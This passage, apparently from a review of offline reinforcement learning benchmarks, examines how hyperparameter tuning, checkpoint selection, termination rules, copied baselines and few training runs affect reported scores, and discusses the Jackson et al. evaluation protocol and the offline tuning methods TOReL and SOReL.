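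Ni and colleagues disclose that they tuned NEUBAY this way and that the methods they compare it with were likewise tuned. For each dataset, they searched over the learning rate of the networks that summarise the episode's history and the weight on real transitions, then reported the best result.

Tuning hyperparameters by testing policies in the real environment can take more experience than the dataset contains. Suppose a researcher tries five values for each of two hyperparameters, trains six policies per combination, and tests each of the 150 policies for 20 episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, the tests take up to 3 million steps, while D4RL's medium locomotion datasets each hold one million.

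Reporting the best combination also inflates the score, for the same reason that picking the highest of ten noisy value estimates does. NEUBAY scored an average of 24.5 on Hopper's random data, with a standard deviation of 28.5 over six training runs, so the standard error is about 11.6. If five combinations were equally good and equally noisy, the highest of their five averages would be about 13.5 points too high. Rerunning the winning combination with new random seeds would remove this bias, though the researcher would still need the simulator.

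### Which methods need the most tuning?

The number of settings differs little between the two families. They differ more in how well one choice works across datasets.

| Method | Type | Settings chosen per dataset or task | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | dynamics model | penalty weight, rollout length | 0.5 to 5; 1 or 5 steps |
| MOPO, retuned by Lu, Ball and colleagues | dynamics model | penalty type and weight, rollout length, number of networks | best weights from 0.21 to 39 |
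| NEUBAY | dynamics model | learning rate, weight on real data | 3×10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴; 0.05 to 0.95 |
| Diffusion-QL | diffusion policy | value weight, learning rate, a switch for a more optimistic Bellman target | value weights from 0.005 to 4.5 |
| NSAC | diffusion policy | guidance strength, critic penalty | strengths from 1 to 100 on locomotion |
| One-step flow Q-learning | flow policy | value weight | five values from 0.001 to 0.5 |

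The last row comes from *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025), a method that trains a flow policy to act in one step.

Wang and colleagues used the same Diffusion-QL settings on all nine locomotion datasets, so its locomotion average of 88.0 comes from a single configuration. NEUBAY and several other dynamics-model methods used settings chosen separately for each dataset. On AntMaze, however, Wang and colleagues needed five different value weights for six datasets.

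Tuning settings separately for each dataset could affect scores as much as the choice between dynamics models and diffusion models. When Lu and colleagues replaced their per-dataset settings with one configuration, their version of MOPO scored about 49 instead of 65. That 16-point drop is larger than VIPO's 13-point lead over Diffusion-QL on locomotion. Newer methods may lose less, and some diffusion policies, such as NSAC, also need separate tuning.

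### A protocol that counts the tuning

Jackson and colleagues argue that scores are often not comparable because researchers tune by different amounts and rarely state how much. They distinguish four problems that all go by the name of offline reinforcement learning:

- Train one policy offline and deploy it without further changes.
- Train several policies offline, test them in the environment for a limited number of episodes, and deploy the best.
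- Train several policies offline, deploy one, and switch between them according to how they perform in use.
- Train one policy offline, deploy it, and keep training it on new data.

Many papers address the second problem without stating how many test episodes they used. Jackson and colleagues also define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each setting, which must stay the same on every dataset. They argue that researchers who change the ranges between datasets are in effect proposing a new method for each task.

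Their protocol measures performance as a function of the number of test episodes:

1. Draw random settings from the method's range and train 20 policies.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
3. Pick 8 of the 20 policies at random and simulate the tuning. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses a policy to test, favouring those with high average returns and those with few tests so far. Each test reveals the return of one stored episode.
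4. After each test, take the policy that the bandit currently rates highest and record its true average return.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 500 random draws and average the results.

Most papers report scores obtained after very many tests, but a score obtained after a few tests is closer to what a hospital or factory could achieve.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) had already found in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* that the preferred method depends on the number of online tests, and that behavioural cloning does well when tests are few. They assumed that each test accurately measures a policy's quality. Jackson and colleagues drop this assumption because luck can raise or lower the score of a single episode.

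### When more testing picks a worse policy

Under this protocol, performance sometimes fell as the number of tests grew. Jackson and colleagues traced the fall to what they call distractor policies, which have a lower average return than the good policies but a higher return in their best episode. They found a cluster of these among policies trained with ReBRAC on Hopper's medium data.

Suppose four of the eight candidate policies return 100 in every episode, and the other four return 105 half the time and 60 otherwise, averaging 82.5. After one test, the bandit has tried only one policy, which is equally likely to be of either kind, so the expected true average of its choice is about 91. After one test of each policy, there is a 94% chance that at least one erratic policy has returned 105 and now looks best, so the expected true average of the choice drops to about 84. Only further tests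 can show that the erratic policy sometimes returns 60.

The dip was larger when the bandit had more policies to choose from. A team that can run only a few test episodes should therefore compare only a few policies, even if it could easily train more.

### Dynamics models under the protocol

Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets: one for each of the three locomotion robots, three for Adroit's pen-turning task, and one each from the kitchen, Maze2D and AntMaze tasks. No algorithm did well on all nine. ReBRAC was the best for at least one number of tests on five datasets, and IQL on four, but both fell behind other methods elsewhere.

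On the six datasets outside locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked higher than sixth, and none beat behavioural cloning at any number of tests. Jackson and colleagues partly blame settings that suit locomotion, the only D4RL tasks on which the original papers tested these methods. This is strong evidence against using the three methods with their published settings on other tasks. It is weaker evidence about newer methods such as LEQ, which was not in the study and did well in AntMaze after its own tuning.

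Jackson and colleagues then built MoBRAC, which keeps MOPO's dynamics model and imagined rollouts but trains the policy with ReBRAC instead of SAC. MoBRAC beat the three older model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. MOPO's weak policy optimiser had therefore limited its scores, whatever the quality of its dynamics model. Unlike SAC, ReBRAC also keeps the policy close to its training data, and this constraint may explain the gain. That explanation would fit MAC's results on manipulation tasks.

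None of the ten algorithms uses a diffusion or flow model, and there appears to be no published test of a diffusion policy or planner under this protocol. The nearest substitute is CleanDiffuser, a shared code library. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses CleanDiffuser's evaluation procedure to compare diffusion and flow policies, and scores its own method over six random seeds with 50 episodes each. A shared procedure makes the final scores easier to compare, but it does not ensure that the methods were tuned equally.

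### Knowing when the robot has fallen

A Hopper or Walker2d episode ends when the robot falls, so a method that simulates episodes with a learned dynamics model needs a rule for when the robot has fallen. MOPO and many later methods copy the exact rule from the simulator's code, and NEUBAY also treats it as known. Jackson and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, but they call access to the rule unrealistic and urge others to avoid relying on it.

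The rule can help a lot. Rewards in Hopper's medium-replay data average about 2.4 per step. If a model let a fallen robot keep earning that reward, then with γ = 0.99 the critic would learn a value near 240 for lying on the ground, when the true value is 0. A model could learn to predict falls from the recorded ones, but it would make mistakes, especially in unfamiliar positions. Diffusion policies don't get this help, since they learn about falls only from the recorded data.

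This advantage cannot explain most of the locomotion gap between the two families, because most of MOBILE's lead over Diffusion-QL comes from HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early.

### Baselines that change between papers

Authors often copy the scores of competing methods from earlier papers. Wang and colleagues did so for the baselines they compared with Diffusion-QL. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy to choose the starting noise of a frozen flow policy, and it takes the scores of all its offline baselines from the flow Q-learning paper. The new method used ten critics while the baselines used two, so it had more parameters.

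Copying scores is harmless if they are reproducible. The next table compares average scores over the nine non-random locomotion datasets. Wang and colleagues listed the published scores for IQL and MOReL, and Ni and colleagues listed the others. The last column averages the scores that Jackson and colleagues obtained when they reimplemented the algorithms from scratch.

| Method | Uses a dynamics model | Published score | Reimplementation |
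|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | no | 77.0 | 78.9 |
| EDAC | no | 93.5 | 88.6 |
| CQL | no | 77.5 | 62.7 |
| MOPO | yes | 85.2 | 64.9 |
| COMBO | yes | 82.0 | 57.4 |
| MOReL | yes | 72.9 | 43.3 |

IQL roughly keeps its published score in the reimplementation by Jackson and colleagues, while the three dynamics-model methods each score 20 to 30 points lower. The published scores are not necessarily wrong. MOPO's 85.2 comes from a retuned version, and some reimplemented results vary widely between training runs, such as MOPO's 46.6 on Hopper's medium data, with a standard deviation of 51.1. Jackson and colleagues checked their code against a library that contains no dynamics-model methods, so coding differences are also possible. Someone who runs one of these older methods without the original settings may get a much lower score.

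Diffusion planners have the same problem. In *What's the Point of Diffusion Planning in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Lo (2025) reran Diffuser with CleanDiffuser, the library used to produce the published AntMaze scores. Diffuser scored 27.2 and 28.5 on the two medium mazes, compared with published scores of 6.7 and 2.0. Lo deliberately changed only the batch size, from 64 to 512. Lo attributes the difference to the batch size and random variation, but was limited to two training runs. On Hopper's medium data, the rerun scored 70.8, compared with 89.5 in the library's published results and 58.5 in Wang and colleagues' table.

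The AntMaze discrepancy doesn't change the ranking, because Diffusion Veteran scores 88.2 on the same mazes. But it shows that a low score for an old planner may partly reflect an unsuitable batch size. Lo also failed to reproduce some results for simpler methods. For example, IQL scored 58.3 on Hopper's medium-expert data, compared with the 91.5 originally reported.

### Few training runs and hand-picked checkpoints

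Most papers average over three to ten training runs, which is often too few to separate the leading methods. NEUBAY's score of 106.4 on Walker2d's medium data is 10.9 points above the previous best, but its standard deviation over six runs is 23.0. The lead is about 1.2 standard errors, so repeating the experiment could easily shrink or reverse it.

Scores also depend on which checkpoints are reported, because a policy's performance fluctuates during training. Some papers report the best result from any point in the run. *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports both that measure and a running average over ten consecutive checkpoints, and calls the average more realistic. Suppose a policy reaches the goal 60% of the time throughout training, and a researcher tests it for 100 episodes at each of 50 checkpoints. By chance alone, the best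 of those 50 scores would be about 71%.

Wang and colleagues measured how the choice of checkpoint affects Diffusion-QL's scores. Their main results use an offline rule that picks the checkpoint with the second or third lowest denoising loss. Choosing the checkpoint by online tests instead raised the locomotion average from 88.0 to 89.3 and the AntMaze average from 69.6 to 75.4. On one of the smallest mazes, the score rose from 66.2 to 84.0. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's final one can therefore skew the result by several points in AntMaze, though the effect on locomotion is small. Ni and colleagues use the final checkpoint for NEUBAY.

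### Tuning with no online interaction

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to do all tuning without a simulator. Their procedure, TOReL, trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the dataset and uses it to evaluate policies. It also works for policies trained without a dynamics model, because the ensemble only has to evaluate them.

TOReL first tunes the ensemble. It looks for settings that minimise the sum of two quantities:

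I = (error of the average prediction) + (disagreement between the models)

Both terms are squared differences, divided by twice the variance of the predicted noise. For methods that themselves use a dynamics model, TOReL also tries to keep the two terms about equal. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the models agree with each other on wrong predictions. TOReL then trains a policy with each candidate setting, runs it in the models, and keeps the setting with the highest median return. The median limits the effect of one badly wrong model. If a policy's returns in five models are 20, 60, 65, 70 and 300, the mean is 103 but the median is 65.

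Fellows and colleagues justify the sum I with a bound. For a policy trained to maximise average return over the ensemble, they show that

regret ≤ 2R · √( 1 − exp( −I/(1−γ) ) )

where regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy, R is the largest possible regret, and I takes its worst value over all policies. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.62R for I = 0.001 and reaches R at about I = 0.003, where it gives no information. The bound is therefore useful mainly as a reason to prefer a smaller I, since it guarantees little about a particular policy.

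In practice, the error term comes from recorded transitions, because the true outcomes of unseen actions are unknown. Like the ensemble penalties, TOReL can therefore fail when all the models agree on the same wrong prediction.

TOReL was tested on IQL, ReBRAC, MOPO and MOReL. Its offline estimate had a strong and statistically significant correlation with the real return on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the ten tasks that allowed a comparison with older offline estimators, TOReL achieved such a correlation on six and the best alternative on four. The bandit of Jackson and colleagues needed an extra 16,000 online samples to match TOReL's choice of ReBRAC settings on HalfCheetah, 36,000 on Hopper, 7,700 on the pen task and 5,000 on the hammer task. On Walker2d it did not catch up within the budget tested. If a sample is one step, 16,000 samples is 16 HalfCheetah episodes, which are trivial to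 collect in a simulator but would be a serious burden with patients.

Their other method, SOReL, also predicts how well the final policy will perform. Much like NEUBAY, it trains a policy with memory to do well on average across the ensemble, and it uses the median return as its forecast. On HalfCheetah, the forecast missed the real return by 120 on average, compared with 470 for a standard estimator that fits a critic to the policy. On Hopper, the errors were 70 and 550. The HalfCheetah figure covers only cases where the ensemble's error and disagreement matched. Fellows and colleagues collected the data for these tests themselves to ensure varied behaviour and broad coverage, so the forecasts may be worse on narrow datasets such as Adroit's human demonstrations.

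The evidence for TOReL has gaps too. Ten of the 28 tasks showed no strong, significant correlation, and the comparison of selected settings has no error bars because repeating about 2,000 training runs would have taken too much compute. The candidate settings came from Jackson and colleagues, who took them from the original papers, whose authors had often tuned them online on the same benchmarks. So TOReL chose offline from a list that earlier online experiments had narrowed. It could evaluate a diffusion policy in the same way, but Fellows and colleagues did not try one.
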